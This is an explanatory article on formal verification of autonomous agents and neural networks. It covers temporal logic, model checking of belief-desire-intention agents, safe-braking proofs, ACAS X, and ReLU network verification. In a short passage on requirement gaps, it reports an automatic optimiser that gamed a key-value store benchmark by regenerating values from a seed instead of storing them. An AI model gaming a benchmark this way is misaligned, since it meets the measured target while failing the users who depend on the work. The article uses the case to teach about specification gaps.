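# Formal verification of autonomous and learning agents, and the limits of coverage metrics

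## What a formal proof about an autonomous system establishes

Formal verification means using mathematical proof to check that a system meets a specification, a set of requirements written in a formal language. Chip designers use it routinely, and programmers have used it on device drivers and operating-system kernels. Researchers also apply it to autonomous agents, which choose their own actions based on what they sense. Examples include driverless cars, planetary rovers, inspection drones, and programs that use a language model to carry out office tasks.

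A formal proof about an autonomous system applies to mathematical models of the agent and its surroundings, and establishes nothing directly about the physical machine. Most of the difficulties with verified autonomy stem from this limitation, as the example of a very small robot shows.

### A robot that stops for people

A proof usually starts from a transition system. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition: a set of states, a set of actions, a relation specifying which states may follow each state under each action, a set of initial states, and labels showing which simple yes-or-no statements are true in each state. A state is a snapshot of everything the model tracks, and a transition is one permitted step between states. An execution is a sequence of states that starts in an initial state and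 follows the transitions, possibly forever.

An agent controls only the outputs in its model. The benchmark paper *TempoBench* (2025) describes this as a game in which, each round, the environment sets all the inputs and then the agent sets all the outputs. The agent wins only if, for every possible sequence of inputs, the resulting sequence of inputs and outputs satisfies the specification.

The robot has one input, p, which means that a person is in its path. It has two outputs, m, which means that the robot is moving, and a, which means that a warning light is on. Both start off. At each step, the robot's program sets the next m to "not p" and the next a to "p".

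| Current state | Next state if p is false | Next state if p is true |
|---|---|---|
| Both off | Moving | Light on |
| Moving | Moving | Light on |
| Light on | Moving | Light on |

The robot has two yes-or-no outputs, m and a, and can reach only three of their four combinations. After the first step, m and a always have opposite values, so the robot never moves with the light on.

### Writing the requirement down

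Requirements on agents nearly always involve time, and ordinary logic has no operators for it. Linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, adds several. "Next φ" is true at a point in an execution if φ is true one step later. "Always φ" is true if φ is true at that point and at every later one. "Eventually φ" is true if φ is true at that point or at some later one. These operators can be nested. Manganaris and colleagues describe an office robot that must "always eventually" be in each of two offices, which means it must visit both infinitely often. The robot must also never enter the conference room while the room is busy, and must eventually reach the break room.

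For the stopping robot, the requirement is "always, if p then next not m", or in symbols G(p → X ¬m), where G means always and X means next. Without the "next", no program could satisfy the requirement, because a person can step in front of a robot that is already moving, and no program can change what the robot is doing at that instant.

This requirement is a safety property, which means that something bad never happens. Any violation occurs at an identifiable step, after a finite number of steps. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and no finite recording can refute it, because the good thing might still happen later. To prove a safety property, one finds an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves. To prove a liveness property, one shows that some quantity keeps decreasing until the system reaches the goal, and that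 it cannot decrease forever.

A system that does nothing satisfies every safety property, as the software newsletter Computer Things points out. A robot bolted to the floor, for example, would meet the stopping requirement. Requiring "always eventually m" as well would rule that robot out, but the stopping robot would also fail, because it never moves if someone stands in front of it forever. One can prove instead that if the path is always eventually clear, this robot always eventually moves, because each step with p false leads straight to the moving state.

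In *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning* (2009), Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas automatically build robot controllers from formulas in which an assumption about the sensor readings implies a guarantee about the robot's behavior. They note that if the environment violates the assumption, the formula is true whatever the robot does, so the guarantee no longer holds.

### Proving it, and how that differs from testing

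Model checking is the automatic exploration of every state a model can reach. For the stopping robot, the model checker examines the six transitions in the table. In three of them p is true, and all three lead to the state where the light is on and m is off. The requirement therefore holds in each of the three reachable states and for executions of any length.

A tester would need 1,048,576 runs to cover every pattern p can take over twenty steps, and a robot that behaved correctly in all of them might still misbehave at step twenty-one. The model checker needs only six checks because the state contains everything about the past that can affect the future. But each extra yes-or-no variable doubles the number of possible states, so large models soon have more states than any computer can check.

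When a property fails, the model checker returns a counterexample. Suppose a programmer writes the rule for the next m as "not p, or m", so that the motor stays on once it has started. The counterexample would begin with both outputs off and the path clear. The robot then starts, a person steps into the path, and the robot keeps moving.

Constraint solvers reach the same result by algebra. A SAT solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, and an SMT solver extends the search to arithmetic and other theories. The solver checks the correct robot by looking for values where p is true, the next m equals "not p", and the next m is true. No such values exist. Because the query doesn't constrain the current state, this result holds for all four combinations of m and a, including the one the robot never reaches.

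Another method is theorem proving, in which a person, a program or both construct a proof and a computer checks every step. For this robot, the proof is one line long. At any step where p is true, the next m is "not p", which is false. Theorem proving is useful for systems with infinitely many states, such as an aircraft whose position and speed vary continuously, but it often takes a lot of skilled labour.

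Robotics researchers have mostly used model checking, which is automatic. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 181 papers from 2007 to 2024 and found model checking in 130 and theorem proving in 18. It suggests that the recent growth of theorem proving may be partly due to state explosion.

Testing means running the system on chosen inputs and observing the result. Azaiez and colleagues quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who said in 1969 that testing "shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". Falsification is a form of testing that automatically searches for an input that breaks the specification. It has the same limit, since a search that finds no such input guarantees nothing, as Manganaris and colleagues note. One advantage of testing over proof is that it can run on the physical machine.

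### The form of the claim, and three gaps

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. *A Review of Verification and Validation for Space Autonomous Systems* (Cardoso, Kourtis and colleagues, 2021) defines verification as establishing whether a system conforms to its specification, and validation as assessing whether it suits its intended use. Formal proof is a method of verification, while validation relies mainly on testing.

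Every result of formal verification can be stated as "implementation P meets specification R in every execution that environment model M allows." The letters come from *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software written by AI agents, but the idea is much older. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes a verifier as a procedure that takes a system, an environment and a property and returns yes or no, usually with a counterexample when the answer is no. The environment depends on the verification task. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) notes that for the code of a device driver, it might be a model of the operating system.

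For the stopping robot, P is the pair of update rules and R is "always, if p then next not m". M lets people appear and vanish in any pattern, but it assumes that p is true exactly when a person is in the path and that the wheels stand still whenever m is off. These are strong assumptions, and a reader of the proof could easily miss them.

Krentsel and colleagues define three ways in which a system can pass its checks and still disappoint the people who rely on it.

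The evaluation gap consists of violations of R, within M, that the chosen check fails to find. For example, a test suite for the faulty robot whose motor stays on might only put a person in front of the robot while it is standing still. The robot stays put, so every test passes. M allows the execution in which someone steps in front of the moving robot, but no test includes it.

The requirement gap is the difference between R and what people want. R covers only people in the path, so a robot that meets it may run into a dog or a glass door. R also allows one more step of motion after a person appears, but it doesn't specify how long a step lasts. Moving for another ten milliseconds might be fine, but a full second might be too long.

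The model gap is the difference between M and the world the system runs in. If the camera misses a child behind a trolley, p is false and the robot drives on, as its rules require. A heavily loaded robot on a wet floor slides after m turns off.

A sound proof closes the evaluation gap but not the requirement gap or the model gap. A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true of the model. Since the proof covers every execution that M allows, it rules out violations even in cases nobody tested. Krentsel and colleagues point out that this depends on the proof system being sound and its trusted base being correct. The trusted base is the core software that everything else relies on, including the program that checks the proof steps. The proof takes R and M as premises, so it cannot show that either was the right one to start from.

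The requirement gap and the model gap are also independent, so closing one does not close the other. Krentsel and colleagues describe a real case that had both. An automatic optimiser, set to speed up a key-value store (a simple kind of database), raised throughput about sixfold by keeping a single seed and regenerating the benchmark's predictable values from it on demand instead of storing the values supplied. The requirements had omitted the duty to preserve arbitrary data, and the benchmark's values were far more regular than real ones. A more realistic benchmark would have narrowed the model gap, but the written requirements would still not have included a duty to store anything.

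Both gaps can close when the question is narrow enough. Krentsel and colleagues use the example of an 8-bit adder, a circuit that must output (x + y) mod 256 for each of the 65,536 pairs of 8-bit inputs. Here R captures the whole intention, and M can contain every case under the fixed rules of Boolean logic. If the circuit's timing, power consumption or behaviour when hot also matters, both R and M have to grow. For open and changing settings, they argue that nobody can, in general, certify that either gap is closed.

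*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) distinguishes abstract guarantees, which are properties of a model and of the data and other materials used in its design, from operational guarantees, which are properties of the deployed system in its actual surroundings. An operational guarantee follows if the abstract guarantee holds and the assumptions connecting the two are true of this machine in this place. If an assumption is false, the mathematics is still correct, but it no longer supports any conclusion about the machine.

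### Why autonomy makes the task harder

All of this applies to ordinary software too, but a proof about an autonomous system depends more heavily on R and M. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) identifies the environment as the main difference, because the correctness of ordinary software is defined relative to a fixed and known machine, whereas the designer of an AI system knows its environment at most partly.

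The standard defence against an unknown environment is to make M deliberately too large, so that it includes everything that could happen and some things that could not. The stopping robot's model treats people this way without any drawback. Seshia and colleagues explain why this approach fails for a car in rush-hour traffic. It may be impossible even to list the relevant variables, and a model in which every other driver may do anything produces so many spurious failures that the analysis becomes useless. Restricting M to plausible driving brings back the risk of leaving out something that matters.

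Sensing errors get less attention than they deserve. Kress-Gazit and colleagues state that they assume perfect sensors and leave relaxing that assumption to later work. Many papers are less explicit. Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers on the control, verification and runtime assurance of physical systems run by software. Of the labels they attached to those assumptions, 53.8 percent concerned modelling and only 8.5 percent concerned sensing or perception. Sensors seem unlikely to matter so little in practice. Cardoso and colleagues report that Robonaut2, a formally verified humanoid robot aboard the International Space Station, developed a sensor-related fault after deployment.

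Learned components cause problems for both P and R. In classical verification, P is a circuit or a program that somebody wrote and can read. If a neural network computes p from camera images, P includes that network, and its behaviour comes from training data. For R, Seshia and colleagues question how anyone could specify a module that tells humans from other objects, since nobody has a mathematical definition of what a person looks like in an image. They advise specifying the whole vehicle, for instance by a minimum distance from every object while it is moving, and leaving the recogniser without an exact specification. That gives a precise R, but someone still has to show that an imperfect recogniser is good enough for the vehicle to satisfy it. Li and colleagues found that papers rarely state their assumptions about neural networks. In the survey by Azaiez and colleagues, 31 of the 181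 papers applied formal methods to a robot with a learned component, and no year had more than six such papers.

Finally, the system and its surroundings keep changing after release. Makers usually declare an autonomous system fit only for a stated set of conditions, called its operational design domain, such as certain roads in certain weather. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, warn that operation outside the assumed conditions can invalidate earlier verification, and that experience, new regulation and shifting social expectations can change which properties matter. An agent that keeps learning also changes P. The proof about the stopping robot covers two specific update rules, so if a software update or the robot's own experience replaces either one, someone has to redo the proof.

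## Proving properties of an agent's decisions and motion from a hand-written model

The stopping robot's program consists of two readable, hand-written rules. Larger agents can have programs of the same kind with dozens of rules. They also have weight and speed, which the robot's model leaves out. Researchers have often verified an agent's decisions and motion separately, using model checking for the decisions and theorem proving for the motion.

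### Decisions written as beliefs, goals and plans

Many hand-written agents follow the belief-desire-intention model. An agent's beliefs are the statements about itself and its surroundings that it stores as true, though some may be wrong. Its desires are long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is pursuing now. The programmer supplies plans, each with a trigger, a guard and a list of actions. In a self-driving lorry, the trigger might be the goal of joining a convoy. The guard might require that the agent believes the convoy's leader has agreed and does not believe the lane change is complete. The actions would hand speed and steering to the driver and request the lane change.

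Farrell and colleagues describe the choice between this rule-based style and machine learning as a compromise, because rules are often easier to verify but learned components usually scale better. Someone also has to write all the rules, and Luckcuck (2020) notes in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* that some problems are hard to express as rules.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, describe a way to check such programs. They first list every belief or message that can reach the agent from outside. In their designs, they can get this list from the code of a separate software layer that turns continuous readings, such as fuel pressure, into yes-or-no statements, such as "thruster x is broken". They then run the agent's program inside a model checker called AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder), with a small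 stand-in program replacing the whole outside world. Each time the agent acts, the stand-in supplies an arbitrary set of beliefs from the list. AJPF saves the state at that point, explores every possible set in turn, and tests the required property on every resulting execution.

AJPF checks the agent's program directly, whereas many model checkers need a separate, simplified model, which can misrepresent the program. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) counts this as a benefit for robots in dangerous places because the code that is checked is the code the robot runs, and checking it beforehand doesn't slow the robot down.

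The result concerns what the agent chooses given its beliefs. Dennis and colleagues replace "always, nothing bad happens" with "always, the agent believes that nothing bad is happening". They argue that it is crucial to prove that an autonomous decision-maker never deliberately chooses an option it believes to be unsafe. For the stopping robot, such a proof would show that the motor never starts while the robot believes someone is in its path, but it would not rule out the motor starting when the camera misses a child behind a trolley.

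Proofs about an agent's beliefs support conclusions about the world only with added assumptions. Dennis and colleagues checked a search-and-rescue robot on a grid of nine squares and proved that if it never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has visited every square. To conclude that the robot will find a buried person, they had to assume that its sensors report a person exactly when one is in the same square, that its motors take it where it believes it is going, and that the person stays still. The third is easy to overlook, but the proof fails without it. All three appear in the theorem, where a reader can dispute them, whereas in a simulation they might be hidden in the code.

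### A satellite and a convoy

Dennis and colleagues also tried the method on control software for a satellite in low Earth orbit. The software had already run in simulation, where a "gremlin" program injected hardware faults, and on a physical test rig. The satellite has thrusters on three axes, each with two fuel lines. It must take up a position in a formation and switch fuel lines if one ruptures.

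| Faults allowed | Property proved | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | If planning and plan execution succeed, the agent eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 10 seconds |
| Thruster x can fail | The same, if switching fuel lines always works and no fault forces an abort | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| Any thruster can fail | If planning succeeds, the agent eventually believes it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |

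The property in the last row is weaker than the one above it. When the researchers tried to state the stronger property for all three thrusters, the automaton the checker needed was too large to build in a reasonable time.

The checking still found faults that the earlier testing had missed. In one, the agent learned of another broken thruster after it had already aborted its manoeuvre. In another, the agent received a report that a thruster it had repaired was broken again. The programmers added plans to handle both. This is good evidence that the method is useful, but it comes from a single program. Both faults also involve information changing unusually fast, where trying every combination of inputs has the greatest advantage over relying on a tester to think of the cases.

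*Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to road vehicles. In a platoon, a human drives the leading vehicle and the others follow automatically. A vehicle that wants to join in the middle asks the leader, which tells the vehicle behind the chosen spot to open a gap of about 17 metres. The joining vehicle may change lane only after this. The paper proves that if a vehicle never believes it has received the leader's agreement, it never starts the lane change, and that it never switches on automatic steering unless it believes it is close enough to the vehicle in front. The agent verification took around 12 hours.

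AJPF was too slow to handle several vehicles at once, and it cannot check timing properties. To verify the platoon as a whole, Kamali and colleagues wrote a second model by hand, which kept each agent's messages and timing but left out its internal reasoning. They checked it with Uppaal, a model checker for systems with clocks. For a leader and three followers, Uppaal took less than three seconds. It confirmed that a vehicle receives permission to join only after the gap has opened, and that joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds. These results assume that the leader handles one request at a time and that vehicles always adjust their spacing on schedule.

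The researchers proved a theorem for combining the two sets of results. The combined result depends on the hand-written model matching the agents' real behaviour. To test this, they extracted formulas from the model and checked them against the agent code. This gives some reassurance, but less than deriving the model from the code automatically would.

The law already sets requirements for other vehicles, but they are difficult to translate into logic. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) describes how Webster and colleagues model checked the control system of an unmanned aircraft against the Rules of the Air, including the rule that two aircraft approaching head-on must each turn right. The rules are about 15,000 words long, and several passages are ambiguous. Webster's team formalised only a subset. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020)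 calls this kind of analysis necessary but not sufficient for confidence in an autonomous aircraft, and compares it to one of the many tests a human pilot must pass.

### State explosion and abstraction

The satellite's run times illustrate state explosion, the tendency of a model's states to multiply as its parts increase. If each of three beliefs can arrive or not, the agent faces eight possible inputs at every action, and more than a billion input sequences over ten actions. A model checker saves a great deal of work by skipping states it has already visited. But an agent's state includes all its beliefs, goals and half-finished plans, so different histories often lead to different states, which leaves fewer to skip.

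Kamali and colleagues left two procedures out of their verified program. One keeps the platoon safe during a temporary communication delay, and the other dissolves it after a permanent one. When they added these procedures, AJPF could no longer verify any property. The verified program therefore covered normal joining and leaving but not the responses to a communication failure.

The usual remedy is abstraction, which replaces many detailed states with one simpler state. Some abstractions are safe because the simpler model allows everything the detailed one does, and more. For example, Kamali and colleagues replaced "the message arrives within three seconds" with "the message eventually arrives". Anything that holds in every execution of the looser model also holds in every execution of the stricter one. However, the looser model can produce spurious failures. In their model of a car with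 automatic cruise control, Dennis and colleagues let the agent receive reports that the driver was braking and accelerating at the same time. They point out that a faulty sensor could send both reports, even though the combination seems impossible.

Other simplifications remove possibilities. The result from the run where only thruster x could fail does not apply to a satellite whose y thruster breaks. Researchers may call either kind of change a simplification, but only the first kind preserves the proof.

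A crude model can still be useful. Luckcuck cites a study by Sotiropoulos and colleagues in which a low-fidelity simulation could reproduce all but one of 33 bugs that appeared during field tests of a robot. The study covered only one robot and bugs that people had already noticed.

### How much room a moving robot needs

The stopping robot's model doesn't include distance. Suppose the robot travels in a straight line at speed v towards a stationary obstacle. Let b be the deceleration its brakes can always achieve, A its greatest acceleration, and T the longest time between one decision and the next. Systems like this, which combine separate decisions with continuous motion, are called hybrid systems. They have infinitely many states, so verifying them calls for theorem proving.

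If the robot brakes immediately, it takes v/b seconds to stop. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers a distance of v²/2b.

The robot may, however, have just decided to accelerate, and up to T seconds may pass before it can decide again. In that time it covers vT + AT²/2 and reaches a speed of v + AT. It then needs a further (v + AT)²/2b to stop. Adding these distances and rearranging gives the condition under which it may accelerate:

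distance > v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(AT²/2 + vT)

If a robot moves at 1 metre per second, can brake at 2 m/s² and accelerate at up to 1 m/s², and has a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, it needs about 0.41 metres to stop. Braking accounts for 0.25 metres and the reaction time for another 0.16. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, it needs 1.19 metres. The stopping robot's requirement did not specify how long a step lasts, and here that duration makes a difference of nearly 80 centimetres.

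This condition applies at the moment of decision, but the proof has to cover the robot's whole future. The proof therefore uses the invariant "distance > v²/2b", which means the robot could still stop in time if it braked now, and has to show that nothing the robot does can break this invariant.

If the robot brakes for t seconds, the distance to the obstacle falls by vt − bt²/2. Its speed falls to v − bt, so v²/2b falls by the same amount and the margin between them stays the same. If the robot is standing still, neither quantity changes. If it accelerates, the condition ensures there is enough room for T seconds of acceleration followed by braking, so the invariant holds throughout.

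A robot that starts at rest and clear of the obstacle satisfies the invariant, and therefore satisfies it after any number of decisions. Since v²/2b is never negative, the distance stays above zero. The proof doesn't depend on particular values for the variables, so it covers every speed and position, and every robot with working brakes.

### Proofs for robots among moving people

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) proves this result for robots that drive along curves in two dimensions. The proof uses the theorem prover KeYmaera and a logic in which the formula F → [α]G means that every run of the program α that starts with F true ends with G true. Here α is a loop in which the robot chooses an action and then moves for at most T seconds according to differential equations.

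Their program deliberately leaves choices open. The robot may brake at any time, and may accelerate along any permitted curve if the distance condition holds. The proof therefore covers any controller that obeys these limits. The researchers avoided solving the equations for curved paths by proving that the robot always stays within a square around its last position. This simplifies the arithmetic, but the robot may have to keep up to 41 percent further from an obstacle on the diagonal than necessary.

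When obstacles move, safety is harder to define, because no robot can stop a determined person from walking into it. Mitsch and colleagues proved several versions of safety. Passive safety requires the robot to be stationary by the time any collision occurs. A robot could meet that standard by stopping right in front of someone who has no time to react, so passive friendly safety also requires it to leave others enough room to stop. The table applies their formulas to the example robot, assuming people walk at up to 1.5 m/s, react within half a second and slow down at 1.5 m/s² or more.

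| Guarantee | What the proof assumes about obstacles | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Static safety | They never move | 0.41 m |
| Passive safety | They have a known top speed | 1.38 m |
| Passive friendly safety | They also have a known reaction time and braking ability | 2.88 m |

Another version, passive orientation safety, accounts for a robot that cannot see in every direction. The researchers also proved that robots following these rules can reach their destinations and get through intersections, which rules out the trivial solution of never moving.

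The models in these proofs include some of the physics that the stopping robot's model lacked, but someone still has to supply true values. If the proof assumes braking of 2 m/s² and a wet floor allows only 1 m/s², a robot that begins to accelerate with 0.41 metres to spare can hit the obstacle at nearly 0.8 metres per second. Mitsch and colleagues suggest choosing bounds that cover such uncertainty, such as the weakest braking possible on the terrain. They also derive runtime monitors from the proofs to detect when a real robot departs from the model.

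Proofs about motion and proofs about decisions can be combined. Loos and colleagues used KeYmaera to show that cars avoid collisions if each accelerates only when it is a safe distance behind the car ahead. Dennis and colleagues then wrote a cruise-control agent with additional goals, such as driving at the speed limit, and used AJPF to prove that it accelerates only when it believes the distance is safe. Together, the two results rule out a collision if that belief is correct, which depends on the sensors and on the calculation of the safe distance.

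### Aircraft collision avoidance

The most prominent use of hybrid proofs is in verifying ACAS X, a system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to warn pilots when another aircraft comes too close. It issues one of 16 vertical instructions, such as "do not descend" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", or reports that the conflict is over. It is meant to keep aircraft from coming within both 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

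*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) describes how ACAS X chooses an action. Its designers modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities. They calculated a score for every action at every point on a grid of situations, with a large penalty for a near-collision and a small one for disturbing the pilot. In flight, the system looks up the scores at nearby grid points and mostly chooses the action with the highest score.

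A good average score doesn't guarantee safety in every encounter. Cleaveland and colleagues say that checking the table directly is infeasible because it defines 29,212,664 regions in five dimensions, giving at least half a trillion cases. Earlier researchers instead used proof to find the region of positions and speeds in which a given instruction is safe. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives the form of the resulting theorem: if the first instruction is in its safe region and every later one passes the same test, the aircraft never collide, however many times the cycle repeats.

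Suppose two aircraft fly straight at each other at the same height, and one pilot is told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. The ACAS X specification allows the pilot five seconds to respond and assumes an upward acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity. Once it starts to climb, the aircraft takes about five and a half seconds to gain 100 feet. If the two are closing at 1,000 feet per second, the instruction is safe only if they are at least 11,000 feet (just over two miles) apart when it is given.

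Any entry in the table that recommends an instruction outside its safe region is a possible counterexample. In 2015, Jeannin and colleagues, who proved the original theorem, compared it with the then-current version of ACAS X and found encounters in which the system's advice conflicted with the theorem. The aircraft may not collide in these encounters, because the original region assumes that the pilot follows a single instruction forever, and in practice the system may issue a stronger one in time. Later models therefore also accept an instruction if the pilot can follow it for a while and a further instruction then keeps the aircraft apart.

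More seriously, those proofs assumed that the other aircraft flies in a straight line. In the 2002 Überlingen disaster, two aircraft collided even though both had received instructions from TCAS, the predecessor of ACAS X. Cleaveland and colleagues replaced the straight-line assumption with a game between two pilots. Our pilot picks an acceleration first, and the other pilot may then make the worst possible choice within a fixed limit. The researchers proved that under stated conditions our pilot always has a manoeuvre that avoids a collision. The limit is necessary because no strategy can escape a more agile pursuer. The theorem does not show whether the ACAS X table recommends the right manoeuvre in each case, which requires a separate comparison.

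### Adding probabilities

A proof that assumes sensors are always correct is of limited use because sensors sometimes fail. Dennis and colleagues wanted probabilistic results, such as that if sensor data are correct 98 percent of the time and actions succeed 98 percent of the time, then 97 percent of the time the agent never believes it has reached a bad state.

Probabilistic model checking can give such answers. It attaches a probability to each transition and calculates the chance that an execution satisfies the property. The calculation covers all the states of the model rather than estimating from sample runs. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) describes an automatic translation of belief-desire-intention agents into the language of PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. The agent can also query the translated model at runtime to predict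 the consequences of its choices. *Verifying the Safety of a Flight-Critical System* (2015) came from a team that had also applied probabilistic methods to ACAS X.

The answers depend on how failures cluster as well as how often they occur. Suppose a person stands in front of the stopping robot for ten steps, and the camera misses people 2 percent of the time. If each miss is independent of the others, the robot has an 18 percent chance of moving at least once, and practically no chance of moving at every step. If something hides the person for all ten steps or none, both chances are 2 percent. The manufacturer could describe the camera as 98 percent reliable in either case, so whoever writes the model has to find out how the failures cluster.

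### Which methods researchers use, and on what

Of the 181 papers in a 2025 review by Azaiez and colleagues, 117 described their systems using states and transitions, and only 12 used differential equations. To state the required properties, 90 papers used temporal logic and another 21 used a probabilistic version of it. Thirty-one papers, or 17 percent, combined several formal methods, as Kamali and colleagues did, compared with 13 percent in an earlier survey.

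These counts are rough. Azaiez and colleagues searched for model checking, theorem proving and runtime verification by name, which they warn may have inflated the counts for those methods. They also left out the databases of two large academic publishers, so they could find some papers only through a limited search of Google Scholar.

The earlier survey, *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019), listed 63 papers with their tools and examples. Researchers had used tools related to KeYmaera on surgical robots, PRISM on swarms of foraging robots, and other model checkers on underwater vehicles and pilotless aircraft. One entry is Care-O-bot, a home assistant whose behaviour comes from groups of high-level rules. Its users can add behaviours, which a proof about the original rules alone would not cover, and Farrell and colleagues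 report that the researchers provided verification support for those too.

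## Proving properties of a trained neural network

People wrote the plans and braking rules in the previous section, so a verifier can analyse them line by line. It can't analyse a neural network this way, because the network's behaviour depends on thousands or billions of numbers, called parameters, which a training program adjusts until the network's outputs fit a set of examples.

Once training ends, the network is a fixed mathematical function, so we can prove things about it. A typical network passes its input through a series of layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies the values from the previous layer by its own weights, adds the results and a constant called a bias, and applies an activation function to the total. Verification research mostly deals with the activation function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero.

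A verifier takes an input region and an output region from its user and tries to prove that every input in the first produces an output in the second. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives examples of such requirements and close variants. An image classifier should keep its answer when the pixels change slightly. A network that approves loans should treat two applicants alike if they differ only in gender. A small network should always agree with the larger one it replaces. Correctly recognising people is not on the list because nobody can define that mathematically.

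### A network with two neurons

Consider a network with one input x, two neurons and one output:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The claim to prove is that y is at most 1.5 whenever x is between −1 and 1. This is true because y is the absolute value of x, which is at most 1 on this range. But a verifier has to prove it by a method that also works on networks too complex to understand at a glance.

The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which computes lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value, layer by layer. Both x and −x range over [−1, 1], and ReLU turns each range into [0, 1]. Adding them gives a range of [0, 2] for y, and since 2 is more than 1.5, the method fails to prove the claim.

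It hasn't disproved the claim either, because no input makes y equal 2. That would require both neurons to output 1 at once, but one does so only at x = 1 and the other only at x = −1. Interval analysis misses this because it bounds each neuron separately. The bounds are sound, since the true range of [0, 1] lies inside [0, 2], but they are too loose to settle the claim.

Splitting the inputs at x = 0 solves the problem:

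| Inputs | ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | Bounds on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 2] |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| 0 to 1 | [0, 1] | 0 | [0, 1] |

The two halves cover every input, and y is at most 1 in both, so the claim holds.

Branch-and-bound automates this procedure. The verifier bounds the output over the whole input region. If the bounds are too loose to prove the claim, it splits the region, discards any part where the new bounds prove the claim, and splits the rest again. Many tools also run the network on promising inputs to look for a counterexample. If the claim had been that y is at most 0.9, trying x = 1 would have refuted it at once.

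Splitting input ranges works well for a network with a handful of inputs. An image has thousands, so tools for image networks usually split on neurons instead, with one case where a neuron's total is positive and another where it is negative. Neurons whose sign cannot change within the region need no split. Once every neuron has a fixed sign, the network is linear on that piece, and linear programming can compute exact bounds efficiently. Branch-and-bound is therefore complete for ReLU networks as well as sound, meaning that with exact arithmetic and enough time, it proves every true claim and finds a counterexample to every false one.

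### Linear bounds

Splitting multiplies the number of cases, so it pays to tighten the bounds first. Linear bounds do this by keeping x in the formulas. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(x) never rises above the straight line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1), which is (x + 1)/2. Similarly, ReLU(−x) is never more than (1 − x)/2. Adding the two gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

The x terms cancel, which proves the claim without any splitting. The straight line and the graph of ReLU enclose a triangle. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) notes that earlier work on ReLU networks widely used this triangle relaxation.

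Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 stays on or below ReLU, so the lower bound depends on which slopes are chosen. With slope 1 for ReLU(x) and slope 0 for ReLU(−x), the lower bound on y is x, which can be as low as −1. With equal slopes, the terms cancel again and the bound is 0, the true minimum. Good tools search for the slopes that give the tightest bound.

A cruder method uses a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. A common way to get one is to multiply the largest factors by which each layer can stretch the distance between two points. In the two-neuron network, each layer can stretch distances by √2, so the constant is 2. Since y is 0 at x = 0, it can be at most 2 within a distance of 1, which is no better than the interval bound. The advantage is speed. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under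 Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports that such a check takes milliseconds per input and that researchers have applied the approach to models with billions of parameters.

### How hard the problem is

*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) introduced an early solver for ReLU networks and proved that the verification problem is NP-complete. A counterexample is quick to check by running the network on it. But no known algorithm can always find one, or rule one out, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

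Bollig explains the hardness by turning logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle has true-or-false variables and a list of conditions such as "A or B or C". Each variable becomes an input r, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A neuron can test a condition, since 1 − ReLU(1 − r₁ − r₂ − r₃) is 0 if all three inputs are 0, and 1 if any of them is 1. The sum of these results is the number of conditions met, so the puzzle has a solution if some choice of inputs makes the sum equal the total number of conditions.

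However, an input could cheat by taking a value such as 0.5. To prevent this, the construction requires the following to be zero for every variable:

ReLU(r − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − r) − 0.5

This is the two-neuron network again, shifted by a half, and it is zero only when r is 0 or 1. Linear bounds cannot enforce this condition. At r = 0.5 the true value is −0.5, but the triangle relaxation also allows 0, so a verifier has to split the problem into cases. At worst, each extra variable doubles the number of cases.

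Reluplex first satisfies the linear constraints, letting some neurons temporarily break the ReLU rule. It then repairs those neurons one at a time, splitting a neuron into two cases when repairs do not settle the question. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel et al., 2017) showed that this search is also a form of branch-and-bound.

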